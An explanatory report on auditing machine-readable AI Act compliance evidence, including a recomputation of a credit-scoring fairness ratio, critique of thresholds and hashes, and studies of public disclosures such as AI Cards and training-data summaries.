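The top of the fraction is the share of records the combination would have if gender and outcome were unrelated, and the bottom is its actual share. If women with a good outcome have an expected share of 21 percent but an actual share of 18 percent, each of those records gets a weight of about 1.17 and counts for more in training.

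The demographic parity difference is the gap between the rates at which the model predicts an outcome for each gender. After reweighting, it was 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points. The paper calls this a drop but gives no figure for the model without reweighting, so readers cannot tell how much the method helped. The age disparity remained because the weights accounted only for gender.

The evidence bundle for the run contained the results file, a plan of action with one open item for the age check, an analysis of the training script, fingerprints of the data and an inventory listing scikit-learn 1.3.0 and 12 dependencies. It also recorded four processors, 2.1 gigabytes of peak memory and 0.002 kilograms of carbon dioxide. The test shows that the software can produce such a bundle from an ordinary training script. An auditor would still need to check whether the numbers in it are sound.

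The second test used a ready-made model that marks 105 anatomical structures in whole-body CT scans. The software checked three accuracy measures by patients' age and gender and recorded 37 results, without changes to the code that ran the model. The paper does not report the scores, so the test supports only the claim that the method works on a second kind of system.

The paper also places this system in the wrong part of the Act. It cites Annex III, but medical devices normally become high-risk through the separate route that Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues describe for products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A manufacturer that copied the label into its policy file would work to the wrong deadline, December 2027 instead of August 2028.

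### Other formats a team could choose

OSCAL is one of several ways to store compliance evidence as structured data, and the AI Act does not require any of them.

| Format | Main content | Reason to choose it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAL with the added properties | Checks, thresholds, results and fixes | Connects each result to a requirement and a risk | No official recognition for AI evidence when the paper appeared |
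| AI bill of materials | Software, models and datasets in the system | Widely used for software security | A list of parts does not show how a model performed |
| Machine-readable model card | Purpose, performance and limitations | Gives the context that a bare result lacks | Often static, with no common schema |
| AI risk manifest | A signed summary of uses, tests, data and energy | One file for several countries | Still a proposal |
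| Vendor's own format | Whatever the vendor's platform supports | Comes with approval workflows and dashboards | Hard to move to another platform |

A bill of materials is a parts list for software. The two main formats are CycloneDX, which began as a security format, and SPDX, which began as a way to track open-source licences. Both have extensions for AI. Wasi and colleagues point out that a US executive order and government purchasing rules made software inventories a de facto requirement without any treaty, so many companies already have the tools. A team can use an inventory alongside OSCAL, since Venturalítica's software puts a CycloneDX inventory in the same bundle. The inventory helps when somebody discovers a security flaw in scikit-learn 1.3.0, but it doesn't include information about the gender ratio.

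Model cards describe what a model is for, how well it performs and where it fails. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues criticise them as static documents, unconnected to individual training runs. This criticism applies more to common practice than to the format, since a team could generate a new card after every run. Tools such as Google's Model Card Toolkit already produce structured cards, and AI Cards, a later design, pairs structured data with a summary for people.

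The AI risk manifest is the full form of the "AI nutrition label" that Wasi and colleagues propose. Their longest example, for a tool that ranks job applicants, gives a ratio of 0.82 between the selection rates of age groups beside a threshold of 0.80, much as an OSCAL file would. But it also includes a ban on fully automated hiring decisions and a disclosure that the training data under-represents people with non-traditional education. A bank would want this kind of information about a credit-scoring model, but the five credit-scoring controls do not provide it. However, nobody has adopted the format. Wasi and colleagues think formal ratification by a standards body could take four to five years, and the signature in their example is a placeholder.

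Commercial platforms are probably the easiest choice for a company without its own compliance engineers. Kadapatti (2026), in *Introducing the Credo AI SDK*, presents a toolkit that connects Credo AI's governance platform to software that developers already use. Modulos, in *AI governance that runs on a schedule*, advertises repeated tests that keep each verdict with its evidence, and says one customer was ready for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit in four weeks.

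Cilla Ugarte and colleagues object that such platforms store evidence in their own formats, which are hard to transfer between jurisdictions. The concern is reasonable, but the lead author's company, Venturalítica, is a competitor that plans to offer a cloud platform with extra features for businesses. Venturalítica's existing software is open source, so outsiders can at least inspect it and continue developing it if the company stops maintaining it. A buyer can test any vendor, including this one, by asking for a complete export of one system's evidence and trying to open it in other software.

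A provider of a credit-scoring model may currently do best to report test results in OSCAL and keep an inventory in CycloneDX or SPDX. It could describe the model's purpose and limitations in a model card. Few outsiders would need all three, but each would be in a format that other tools can read.

### What the bundle leaves out

The method covers Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, which set requirements for a high-risk system before it goes on sale. It does not cover monitoring the system afterwards or reporting serious incidents. The paper suggests that a second program could reuse the same controls for these tasks, but does not build one. The method also excludes a bank's duties under data protection and financial services law, although one incident could require reports under several of these laws.

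The two tests used a table of loan records and a set of medical scans. Nobody has yet shown that the method works for language models or recommender systems, and the paper excludes general-purpose models with systemic risk because a different part of the Act governs them. Language models would be harder to test than credit-scoring models. A credit-scoring model gives one answer per applicant, so it is easy to compare rates between groups, but a chatbot's developer would first have to decide which features of its replies to count.

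Organisational duties are missing too. Articles 16 and 17 require a provider to have a quality management system with clear staff responsibilities. In the credit-scoring test, the plan of action records the failed age check as an open item, but it cannot show that anyone at the company is responsible for closing it.

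## Auditing a machine-readable evidence bundle

An auditor who receives an evidence bundle must check whether the files are readable, whether anyone has altered them, and whether their contents are right. Software can do the first two checks in seconds. Checking the contents takes data and some knowledge of statistics and law, so it makes sense to work from the easiest check to the hardest.

| Step | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
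|---|---|---|
| 1. Validate the files against the schema | Other software can read them | Whether the values are true |
| 2. Check hashes, signatures and timestamps | Nobody has changed the files since a known moment | Whether they were right at that moment |
| 3. Recompute the metrics from the data | The arithmetic is correct | Whether the metric measures what its name suggests |
| 4. Check what each metric measures | The figure bears on the stated risk | Whether the pass mark is a sensible one |
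| 5. Question the thresholds | Someone can defend the pass mark | Whether other risks went untested |
| 6. Look for missing controls | The tests cover the main risks | How the system behaves once customers use it |

The credit-scoring results published by Cilla Ugarte and colleagues are a good test case for these steps, because the dataset is public and anyone can repeat the work. The gender ratio of 0.818 passes the first two steps, but the third shows that it most likely compares two groups of men.

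### Schema, hashes and signatures

The results file from the credit-scoring test passed validation against version 1.2.1 of the official OSCAL schema. Another OSCAL tool can therefore open it and find the measured value and the verdict, but validation doesn't show that either is correct.

Validation catches even fewer errors than usual in the 16 properties that the paper adds to OSCAL. OSCAL stores the value of an added property as text, so authors following Venturalítica's policy guide write the threshold as a string. A threshold of "fairly high" would satisfy the official schema, and the error would appear only when the software tried to compare a number with it. An auditor who handles many bundles could write a second, stricter schema for these properties.

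A hash is a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. SHA-256, the method used here, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing a single character in the file produces a completely different hash. Venturalítica's *Level 3*, a tutorial on auditing with the company's software, calls the hash of a whole session a "Digital Seal" and says users "can now prove to a regulator exactly what happened during the audit".

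That promise is too strong, because a developer who dislikes a result can edit the data, run the script again and get a new seal that is just as valid. The hash is useful only to someone who received it before the dispute began, or who has an independent copy of the original file. In the tutorial's example, an auditor asks whether the developer tested on the real dataset or first filtered out the rejected loans. For the German Credit data, the auditor could download the public file and compare hashes. A bank's own customer records are not public, so the auditor would have to take a fresh extract from the bank's systems.

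It would help to add a digital signature, which ties a file to whoever holds a particular key, and a timestamp from an independent service, which shows that the file existed by a certain date. The paper mentions neither and relies on times recorded during the run, on a computer that the developer controls. Saparning's proposed licence for AI systems is stricter because each certificate would carry a signature and the hash of the full audit file, so a developer could not swap the evidence after approval without anyone noticing. Recomputing the hashes would reveal later tampering, but it would not remove the need to trust the vendor, as Saparning claims it would, because the vendor still supplies much of the evidence.

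An example in Venturalítica's API reference, which supplies a ready-made accuracy of 0.92, shows how little these two steps prove. If the developer had made up that figure, the file would still have a valid structure, a matching hash and a verdict of "pass". Somebody has to go back to the data to find out whether the file's contents are true.

### Recomputing the gender ratio

The paper's results table gives a ratio of 0.818, which passes the control, but its text gives 0.787, which fails it. The lower ratio comes from "positive" rates of 35.16 percent for women and 27.68 percent for men. The paper does not reconcile the two ratios. The discrepancy could have an innocent cause, for example that one figure comes from the full dataset and the other from a part of it.

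The data can settle most of this. Penn State's course page *Analysis of German Credit Data* breaks the 1,000 records down by a column that combines sex and marital status. The page swaps the headings for good and bad credits. For example, 36.33 percent in its "good credits" column gives a whole number of people (109) when multiplied by the 300 bad credits, but not when multiplied by the 700 good ones. The counts below correct the headings and use the labels from the older version of the dataset, the one the paper used.

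| Code | Label in the dataset | Good credits | Bad credits | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Men, divorced or separated | 30 | 20 | 60.0% |
| 2 | Women, divorced, separated or married | 201 | 109 | 64.8% |
| 3 | Men, single | 402 | 146 | 73.4% |
| 4 | Men, married or widowed | 67 | 25 | 72.8% |

Of the 310 records labelled as women, 109 (35.16 percent) are bad credits, as are 191 (27.68 percent) of the other 690. Both percentages match the paper exactly, so "positive" in its text means a bad credit risk, and the rates cover all 1,000 records. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, which hosts the dataset, codes good credits as 1 and bad credits as 2. A program that treated the higher number as the positive class would produce this result.

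The Four-Fifths Rule compares how often groups get a favourable outcome, such as a job. With good credit as the outcome, the rates are 64.8 percent for women and 72.3 percent for men. The ratio is about 0.90, comfortably above the 0.8 threshold.

That still leaves 0.818 unexplained, and neither way of comparing women with men produces it. This does:

$$\frac{30/50}{402/548} = \frac{0.600}{0.734} = 0.818$$

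The calculation divides the lowest share of good credits among the four codes by the highest. The lowest share is for divorced or separated men, and the highest is for single men. If the software calculated the figure this way, the "gender" control compared two groups of men, and the women in the dataset had no effect on the result.

| Ratio | Outcome counted | Groups compared | Against 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
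| 0.787 | Bad credit | Records labelled men and women | Below |
| 0.818 | Good credit | The lowest and highest of four codes | Above |
| 0.897 | Good credit | Records labelled women and men | Above |

The explanation for 0.818 is inferred, because the paper does not give the formula, but it fits to three decimal places. An auditor could confirm it by reading the metric's source code, which is open. A different data split is an unlikely explanation, because Venturalítica's *Level 1*, a tutorial that runs the same three data checks, prints 0.818 for all 1,000 rows, and the rates in the paper's text also match all 1,000 rows.

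The control also barely passed. Only 50 men are in the divorced or separated group. If 29 of them had been good credits instead of 30, the ratio would have been 0.791 and the control would have failed. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.03, so the data are compatible with both a serious disparity and none. The results table gives only the ratio and the verdict.

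It also matters whether the ratio compares good outcomes or bad ones. Suppose a lender approves 95 percent of men and 90 percent of women. The ratio of approval rates is 0.95, which passes easily. The ratio of refusal rates is 0.50, because the lender refuses women twice as often. Both ratios correctly describe the same decisions, so a reader who sees only "disparate impact" and a number cannot tell which one a company has reported.

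### What each metric measures

Even 0.897 is unreliable, because the column behind it does not record sex. In 2019 the UCI Machine Learning Repository published a corrected version of the dataset after researchers found severe coding errors in the old one. Its *South German Credit* (2019) states that "sex cannot be recovered from the variable", because single men and women who are not single share code 2. The group that the paper calls female therefore includes single men. The paper's text also counted people with code 4 as men, but the corrected labels show that code 4 contains women.

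No ratio calculated from this column can show how women are treated in the data. In Venturalítica's walkthrough, the check after training uses the same column, so the demographic parity difference of 0.012 would have the same fault. If the column was also used to reweight the records, the reweighting balanced the wrong groups.

The software makes this mistake easy. Venturalítica's *Column Binding* explains that if a developer does not say which column holds gender, the software searches for one using a list of familiar names, which includes "Attribute9", the column in question. A developer could therefore get a gender result without looking at the column. The list of names for the outcome is worse, since it includes both "approved", which is what an applicant hopes for, and "default", which is a failure to repay. An auditor should insist on seeing which column the software used and what each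 of its values means.

The outcome also differs from what the control's description suggests. The policy in the *Level 1* tutorial refers to "loan approvals" and "rejected loans", but according to the corrected documentation, the column records whether people who had received credit kept to their contracts. The data therefore exclude the applicants whom the bank turned away in the 1970s. The ratio can warn a developer that a model might learn a difference in repayment between groups, but it cannot show that a lender approves those groups at similar rates.

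The mix of good and bad credits in the sample also affects the results. The bank's data came from 1973 to 1975, and the sample included a far higher share of bad credits than the bank really had. If 5 percent of the bank's loans had gone bad, rather than the sample's 30 percent, and the oversampling affected every group equally, the ratio of 0.818 would rise to about 0.97. The 0.787, which counts bad credits, would fall to about 0.72.

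#### The failed age check

The age check failed at 0.286, the worst result in the table. The tutorial describes this control as using "raw age", and it points the software to the column for age in years. The software apparently treated each year of age as a separate group, and some of those groups contain very few people. Penn State's counts make it possible to try wider groups:

| Age groups | Lowest share of good credits | Highest share of good credits | Ratio |
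|---|---|---|---|
| Single years (the published result) | Not reported | Not reported | 0.286 |
| Five bands | 57.9% (25 and under) | 75.0% (60 to 64) | 0.77 |
| Two bands | 57.9% (25 and under) | 72.8% (over 25) | 0.79 |

The age control would have passed its threshold of 0.50 with either set of bands. The data do show an age disparity, but it is much smaller than the published figure suggests, and it affects young people. A ratio alone does not show which group is worse off. The tutorial introduces the control as protection against discrimination towards elderly applicants, whose repayment record here is slightly better than average.

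#### Class balance and accuracy

The class balance control has a smaller version of the same problem. Its description requires the minority class to make up at least 20 percent of the dataset, but the software divides the size of the minority class by that of the majority class. Bad credits make up 30 percent of this dataset, yet the reported value is 0.429 (300 divided by 700). This dataset passes under either calculation, but one with only 17 percent bad credits would score about 0.205 and pass despite failing the requirement as described.

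The accuracy requirement of at least 0.70 is harder to justify. The model scored 0.795, but a program that approved every applicant would score 0.70, since 70 percent of the records are good credits. That program would also treat all groups identically, so its demographic parity difference would be zero. On data with this mix of records, it would pass both of the controls applied after training.

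Judging models this way goes against the dataset's documentation. The UCI Machine Learning Repository supplies a cost table in which accepting a bad customer is five times as bad as turning away a good one. Under that table, approving everybody in the dataset incurs 1,500 penalty points and refusing everybody incurs 700. The paper does not report this total for its model.

### Questioning the thresholds

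The policy file's only justification for the gender threshold is the Four-Fifths Rule, which comes from US guidelines on hiring. The software company DataRobot illustrates the rule in its documentation with an employer that hires 60 of 70 men but only 5 of 30 women, so the hiring rate for women is about 0.19 times the rate for men. The guidelines give no reason why a European lender should use the same cut-off for credit.

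Under EU law, a rule or practice is indirect sex discrimination if it puts one sex at a particular disadvantage and the organisation cannot justify it objectively. The law sets no numerical threshold, so a ratio of 0.75 could be lawful if the lender can justify the difference, and one of 0.85 could be unlawful if it cannot. *Group Fairness Metrics*, a tutorial for developers, warns that satisfying such a metric "definitely does not directly imply legal compliance".

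Automatic checks need a numeric threshold, and 0.80 is at least one that many people know. Cilla Ugarte and colleagues also say openly that setting thresholds requires ethical judgement, which the software does not supply. Their justification field makes the choice visible, but a citation is a weak justification. An auditor should ask why the rule suits this decision. The auditor should also ask whom the company consulted, because the published excerpt omits the field for consultations.

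The age threshold is 0.50 and the gender threshold is 0.80, with no explanation for the difference. The reason may be legal, since EU law bans sex discrimination in access to goods and services, while its main directive on age discrimination covers employment. It may also be statistical, since single years of age give small groups and erratic ratios. Either reason would be worth recording, because the choice of threshold changes the results. All three ratios in the age table would fail at 0.80, but only the published one fails at 0.50.

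A company can easily change a pass mark. The model's accuracy was 0.795, which would have narrowly failed the 0.80 required by the sample policy in Venturalítica's guide. An auditor who sees a result just above or well above its threshold should check whether the company set that threshold before or after seeing the result.

### Looking for what is missing

An auditor can begin by comparing the number of controls in the policy with the number of findings in the results. The credit-scoring policy has five controls and the results contain five findings, so the software did not skip any. This check is worth automating because the software can skip controls without reporting it.

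The count is harder to explain for the medical system, where three accuracy measures produced 37 results. Since 37 is not divisible by three, the measures cannot all have covered the same number of patient groups. Perhaps one result is an overall score, or one group had too few patients for one of the measures. The paper gives no breakdown, so an auditor would ask for one.

Then the auditor has to compare the controls with the risks, which no file can do alone. Several gaps stand out in the credit-scoring policy:

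- The age check failed before training, but no control tests the trained model's predictions by age.
- The dataset records whether each borrower was a foreign worker, and no control uses that column.
- No control tests whether the model makes more mistakes about one group than another. A model can approve two groups equally often while wrongly refusing far more good customers in one of them.
- No control covers cybersecurity or human oversight, although the method is meant to address Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, which require both.

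This policy was built to demonstrate the software, and a real lender would presumably write a longer one. But every file in the bundle would look the same if a lender had stopped at five.

Saparning's proposal handles this better in one respect, because it would refuse a licence if required evidence were missing. But somebody would still have to list the required evidence, and a developer could submit a worthless report. Saparning expects the check to prevent "paper compliance", but a developer could pass it by submitting the figure of 0.818.

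### Whether the right law applies

An auditor also has to check the legal claims in a bundle. For example, one label puts the medical imaging system under point 5(a) of Annex III instead of Annex I, but point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for public benefits and services, including healthcare. The word "healthcare" may have caused the confusion.

The mistake affects the deadline and can also affect who assesses the product. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues explain that the Annex I route applies only where the product laws require an outside body to assess the product. A manufacturer that wrongly believed it was under Annex III might assume that it could assess its own compliance when it needed a notified body.

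Classification can be difficult even for specialists. Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues asked five AI ethics experts about an open-source tool that marks structures in medical scans and also predicts body statistics. Three considered it high-risk, one thought it prohibited, and one could not tell. The researchers' own software classified it as high-risk, but as a form of biometric categorisation. A schema does not help here, because any of these answers would be valid text in the field.

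### What a regulator can demand

An outside auditor works with whatever the developer hands over, but a market surveillance authority has legal powers to get more, including nearly everything this audit needed.

Article 21 of the AI Act requires providers to give an authority, on a reasoned request, all the information and documentation needed to show that a high-risk system complies, along with any logs they control. Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing datasets, where this is relevant and necessary for their work. This access can be remote, for example through a direct software connection. An authority could therefore have asked for the German Credit records, or a bank's equivalent, and repeated the gender calculation itself.

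Source code is harder to get, because an authority has to try other methods first. That restriction would matter less than it seems here, because the counts were enough to show that 0.818 did not compare women with men, and the code was needed only to confirm why. A regulator that could not reproduce a figure from the data could also argue strongly that its other methods had proved insufficient.

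Timing is a bigger obstacle. The 2026 amendments postponed the part of the Act containing Article 21, so for credit scoring it starts on 2 December 2027. Article 74, in a different chapter, has applied since August 2026, but it faces the same objection as the right to an explanation, that no credit-scoring model is legally high-risk yet. Until December 2027, a financial supervisor may find its existing powers over banks more useful.

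### Whether regulators can do the work

The Act requires member states to give their authorities enough money and staff, including permanent staff who understand AI, data, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and the relevant standards. They had to name those authorities by 2 August 2025. Their lack of readiness was one reason for the 2026 postponement, and the extra time could help the authorities that use it to recruit.

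Credit scoring is one of the better cases because financial supervisors already employ people who examine the statistical models banks use to calculate their capital requirements. They could recalculate every ratio in this audit. An authority that normally checks toys or lifts would have more to learn. The AI Office in Brussels has its own technical staff but would rarely see a bank's credit-scoring bundle.

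The mathematics of the gender audit was easy, requiring only division and a table of eight counts. The hard part was knowing that "positive" might mean bad credit, that the column might not record sex, and that a corrected dataset existed. A competent generalist might never spot these things, though someone with experience of credit data might do so in an hour.

Structured evidence does let the few people with that expertise audit more lenders. A program could divide 27.68 by 35.16, compare the answer with the reported 0.818, and flag the mismatch without anyone reading the file. It could run the same check on two hundred lenders in a morning. It could also list every lender whose "gender" column has more than two values, or whose accuracy threshold is no higher than the accuracy a model would get by approving everyone. Doing this with two hundred slide decks would take months.

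The kind of dashboard that Cilla Ugarte and colleagues expect would also help inspectors decide which companies to examine first. But for the credit-scoring bundle, a simple dashboard would flag the age check, where the published figure greatly exaggerates the problem, and show the gender check in green, as a pass. Inspectors would therefore need to sample passed checks as well as failed ones.

The paper deserves credit for reporting the rates for both groups. It rightly says that an auditor needs this detail "to verify the underlying distribution, not just a pass/fail flag". If it had published only the results table, or a sentence stating that the gender test had passed, nobody could have discovered that the figures disagreed.

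Software may eventually help with the judgement too. In a study by Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues, an AI model reviewed 37 draft legal requirements and agreed with the majority of the experts on the correctness and completeness of every one. But the experts approved nearly all of them, so the study is weak evidence of whether the model would detect a bad one. A better test for a regulator's tool would use bundles with known errors, which could include this credit-scoring bundle.

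In the meantime, authorities could ask every provider to report how many people in each group had each outcome, what each group's label means, and which outcome counts as favourable. For the gender control, this would be eight numbers and a few lines of text. Any reader with a calculator could then reproduce all three ratios.

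## Writing and testing the public version

A refused loan applicant needs to be able to learn from the public version that software scored her and whom to call about it. The eight counts behind the gender result include neither fact, and the evidence bundle contains few facts of this kind. The writer will probably spend more time asking colleagues for them than rewording JSON.

### What the evidence file lacks

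| Applicant's question | What the credit-scoring bundle holds | What the writer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| What does the system decide, and about whom? | The names of a policy and a dataset | That it scores people who apply for loans, and how the bank uses the score |
| What did the developer test, and what failed? | Five results, including one failure | What each result means for an applicant |
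| What did nobody test? | Nothing | The gaps, such as the model's predictions by age |
| Who is responsible? | An open item for the failed check, with no sign of who must close it | The developer, the bank and a contact |
| How can I object? | Nothing | Where to ask for reasons, a review or a regulator's help |

Gaps in testing are the hardest to report, because the writer has to look for them as an auditor would. Developers tend to neglect reporting them. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in which developers often described the training but wrote little about the evaluation.

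The writer also has to leave things out. Allison-Hope and Wallace borrow a test from financial reporting, under which information is material if omitting it could reasonably be expected to influence the main readers' decisions. An applicant deciding whether to challenge a refusal needs to know that the age check failed, but not which version of scikit-learn the developer used. A paragraph about the company's AI ethics committee would probably fail the test too. Allison-Hope and Wallace observe that companies often report on their programmes and practices, although the real risks are more likely to matter to readers.

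### AI Cards, a summary linked to a file

*AI Cards* (Golpayegani, Hupont and colleagues, 2024) presents the most developed design for a paired document. Each card describes one use of an AI system in nine sections and gives the web address of a machine-readable version.

| Section | Main contents | What a loan applicant could learn |
|---|---|---|
| General information | Version, provider, developer, techniques | Who made the system |
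| Intended use | Field, purpose, capability, deployer, people affected | That the bank scores applicants |
| Key components | Models and datasets, with links | Little |
| Data processing | Whether the system uses personal data | Whether it uses hers |
| Human involvement | Whether people know about the system and can challenge or correct its output | Whether she can object, but not how |
| Risk profile | Likelihood and severity of risks, and types of safeguard | That a risk to rights exists, but not what it is |
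| Quality | A chart of accuracy, robustness and similar qualities | Little without an explanation |
| Planned changes | What will change, and how often | Whether the system may soon work differently |
| Regulations and certification | Laws, standards and codes the system follows | Which laws the provider says it complies with |

The machine-readable version is a file that uses an ontology, a published vocabulary that defines terms and the relations between them. Software can search these files, for example to find systems with no safeguard against discrimination. It can also produce the card from the file, as Golpayegani (2025) explains in her doctoral thesis, *Semantic Frameworks to Support the EU AI Act's Risk Management and Documentation*.

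The worked example is Proctify, a tool that watches students through a webcam during online exams and alerts an instructor to suspicious behaviour. The risks its provider has identified include lower accuracy for students with darker skin and more false alarms for those who wear glasses or have a disability that affects their facial behaviour. The card summarises the risks without these details, but the file has an entry called `inaccuracy_risk_for_darker_skin`.

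A student with darker skin would therefore learn more from the code than from the card. The card protects confidential information and is short enough to read, but it leaves out the fact this student most needs. Anyone who adapts the design for the public should name the main risks in words and add a section on what nobody has tested.

### The AI Cards survey

Golpayegani and colleagues surveyed 23 master's students on a data governance course at Dublin City University, after a session that introduced the AI Act and the cards. The students rated the design on the System Usability Scale, which uses ten statements to produce a score out of 100. The mean was 66.3, slightly below the 68 that researchers usually quote as average. The students moderately agreed that users would need a technical person's support, giving that statement 3.35 on a scale from 1 to 5.

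Four of the 23 students saw no value in the cards for communicating with the public. The other 19 saw at least some, but they were students of law and data predicting what other people would find useful. No lay readers took part. Several students asked for information a lay reader would need even more, such as the system's limitations and a key to the abbreviations.

In her thesis, Golpayegani reports the second phase that the paper announced. This phase added 18 academics and 9 people from industry, policy and standards bodies, for a total of 50 participants. The mean score fell to 62.95, which implies an average of about 60 among the 27 new participants. Golpayegani calls the overall score "fairly good" and suggests that an interactive version would do better.

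Some comments were harsher. One AI researcher found the cards "very confusing", and another participant thought them both too simplistic and too busy. But 86 percent of the 50 rated the human-readable card useful for presenting key information, and one thought communicating with the public might be its greatest contribution.

The second phase had no lay group either, because even its widest call for participants targeted people who already knew the AI Act. Participants in both phases gave opinions but did not have to find a fact on a card or explain what it meant, so the survey cannot show whether even the specialists understood the cards.

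### Evidence from lay readers

Bogucka and colleagues, most of whom work at Nokia Bell Labs, designed a one-page card showing an AI system's benefits, risks, safeguards, data and contact details. They used a task to compare the card with a full report containing the same information. The 235 participants were 65 developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public chosen to match the US population by age, sex and race.

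Each person used the card for one system and the report for another. The systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises faces and a car park camera that reads number plates. The members of the public had to email the company that used the system, either to thank it or to ask it to remove the system, and give their reasons. Two of the researchers graded the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document the writer had used.

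| Members of the public | Card | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the email (out of 5) | 2.92 | 1.91 |
| Arguments per email | 2.34 | 1.57 |
| Time taken | 5 min 26 s | 6 min 34 s |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 63 | 49 |
| Preferred it | 70% | 30% |

The effect is large. Members of the public with the card scored higher than compliance experts with the report, who averaged 2.31, although the two groups had slightly different tasks. The task resembles that of a refused applicant, who has to use a document to argue with an organisation.

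But the graders had helped create the card, and they gave marks for mentioning risks and safeguards, which the card sets out together. They did not separately count factual mistakes, so a fluent email based on a misreading might have scored well. The average score was also only 2.92 out of 5. One participant complained that a filled-in box was no use without an explanation of what it meant.

Older experiments with privacy policies tested whether people got the facts right. In 2009, Aleecia McDonald and colleagues asked 749 internet users questions about companies' policies and found that no format let people understand the policies reliably. Policies with better readability scores did not produce better answers. A year later, Patrick Kelley and colleagues tested five formats on 764 people. Standardised tables and short standardised text helped people find information faster and more accurately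 than ordinary policies did.

These findings should make companies cautious about relying on a readability formula. Bogucka and colleagues used one to calculate that their card suited readers aged 16 or 17. Such a calculation is useful for spotting long sentences, but it does not show that readers of that age would understand the card. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that policies aimed at "nutrition facts for AI" take only limited account of research on effective disclosure.

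### One page or layers

A layered report gives readers a short summary first and lets them open more detailed documents. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) proposes a layered label for the effects of AI on people, with links to the underlying measurements, transcripts and reliability audits. The Nokia card has a code that readers can scan with a phone to open the full report.

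Layers are the better choice for credit scoring because applicants and statisticians need different amounts of detail. But people may stop at the first layer. In McDonald's experiment, readers answered questions faster with layered policies than with ordinary ones, but less accurately. The first page therefore has to make sense alone and include any serious failure. A bank that put "we test our software for fairness" on the first page and the failed age check on the third would mislead most of its readers, even if every sentence were true.

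A provider could publish three layers: a statement of about 150 words, a page with the five results and the number of people in each group, and the machine-readable files. The page is easy to forget, but it helps readers such as journalists and debt advisers, who may be willing to read a table but unable to read OSCAL.

### Prose, table or label

Labels are quick to read, but somebody has to decide what to leave out. People interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) found the simplicity of AI labels helpful but missed the detail, and they disagreed about whom the labels were for. A single grade would suit the credit-scoring model particularly badly, because passing four of five checks sounds like a good mark and the grade would hide the failed check.

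A table works well for comparing several tests or lenders, so it belongs in the middle layer. The first layer should be prose, because an applicant needs to know how the facts are connected, for instance that the bank, not the software company, will answer her complaint. Numbers should appear as frequencies, because research cited by Bogucka and colleagues suggests that people who struggle with numbers understand "3 out of 10" better than "30%".

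People may trust a company less if its documents are short. Bogucka and colleagues also describe an experiment by Bracamonte and colleagues in which non-experts found short model cards easier to understand than long ones but considered the AI slightly less trustworthy. Lower trust is not necessarily bad, since a longer document can impress people who have not understood it.

Readers also have little reason to trust a label just because it is clear. App developers fill in the privacy labels that Apple requires them to publish. In 2022 Konrad Kollnig and colleagues reported in *Goodbye Tracking?* that about 80 percent of the apps they studied that claimed to collect no data contained at least one tracking library. A tracking library does not prove that an app collects data, but about two-thirds of these apps contacted a known tracking company when first opened. People who understood those labels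 perfectly would often have believed something false. A public version should therefore state who checked the results, or that nobody did.

### A public document the law already requires

Under Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, must publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they used for training. These summaries show how companies write for outsiders when they have an official form to fill in. According to slides from the AI Office (2025), the summary should be comprehensive rather than technical. It should help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, while taking account of trade secrets.

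The form is in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, describe it as a six-page word-processor document with three sections:

1. General information covers the provider, the model and the types of data, such as text or images.
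2. The list of data sources covers public datasets, private datasets, websites the provider crawled, user data, synthetic data and anything else.
3. Data processing covers how the provider respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content.

The form requires less than campaigners wanted. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises it for accepting broad ranges for the size and composition of datasets, where the organisation had proposed precise figures. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the form requires less detail about licensed data. Providers must publish the summary on their own website and wherever they distribute the model.

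The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Older models have until August 2027 to comply. Another law firm's account, WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, says the Commission will not audit the content of the summaries but can act on complaints.

#### What the published summaries disclose

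In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues found only four summaries, plus a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model. They found none from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. They scored each document on up to 242 points, covering transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and usefulness (whether people can find it, understand it and act on it). The summary for Apertus, a Swiss public-interest model, scored highest, with 93 percent for transparency and 97 percent for usefulness. The Phi-4 document scored 33 and 25 percent, although Microsoft had not labelled it as the legal summary.

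Enforcement led to many more summaries. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an undated later count, lists 80 summaries and another 46 models that appear to need one. Of the 64 graded summaries, 27 received D+ or lower for usefulness, including every one from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The seven that received an A+ came from four smaller providers.

The weak summaries are mostly readable, but they omit facts that people could use. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) gives several examples:

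- Most providers name Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, but not which version they used.
- No provider names the specific websites it crawled, although the form asks for them.
- Some providers do not identify their crawlers, so website owners cannot block them.
- Some use vague wording, such as that the company "may use" a method to filter illegal content.

Suppose a newspaper wants to know whether a company trained a model on its articles. The statement "We used Common Crawl" is clear, but the newspaper still cannot tell, because the contents of Common Crawl change from version to version. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the summaries will help rightsholders assess what type of content a provider used and how far it respected the rules on copying. A summary can help with assessing the type of content without showing whether this newspaper's articles were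 used.

A mediocre grade does not prove that a provider broke the law, because Blankvoort and colleagues counted optional fields as if they were mandatory. One researcher scored each document and another verified the scores, but nobody asked newspapers or artists to use the documents. A high grade can also reflect having relatively little to disclose, as with Bria AI, which reported using only licensed data and received an A for usefulness.

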